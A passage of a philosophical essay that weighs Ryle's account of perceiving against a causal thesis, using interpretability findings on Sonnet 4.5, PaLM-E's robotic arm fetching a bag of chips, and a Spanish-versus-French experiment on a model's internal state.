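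Gurnee and colleagues report that their method showed Sonnet 4.5 had recognised a face in a picture it was given. This shows that the picture affected the model's internal state, but not that the state then affected an answer. Google's PaLM-E provides better evidence of perception. It combines a language model with a robotic arm, and according to Goldstein and Levinstein it can pick out a bag of potato chips from the other objects on a counter. The instruction to fetch the bag does not give its location. Unless the engineers always put the bag in the same place, the arm can succeed regularly only if it uses what the camera shows.

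PaLM-E therefore meets much of Ryle's standard for perceiving. The bag is really there, and PaLM-E has learned what such things look like and uses this to guide its next movement. Schwitzgebel would add that it may have no experience of how the bag looks, but Ryle came to think that perceiving does not require sensations.

The experiment with Spanish and French shows where Ryle's account of perceiving differs from the causal thesis. After the exchange, the model's internal state leads it to name Victor Hugo and to translate "hello" as "Bonjour", as it might if it had recognised a French passage. A causal theorist who looked only at what that state can do would have to count it as recognising French. Ryle would say the model had not recognised French, because the passage was in Spanish.
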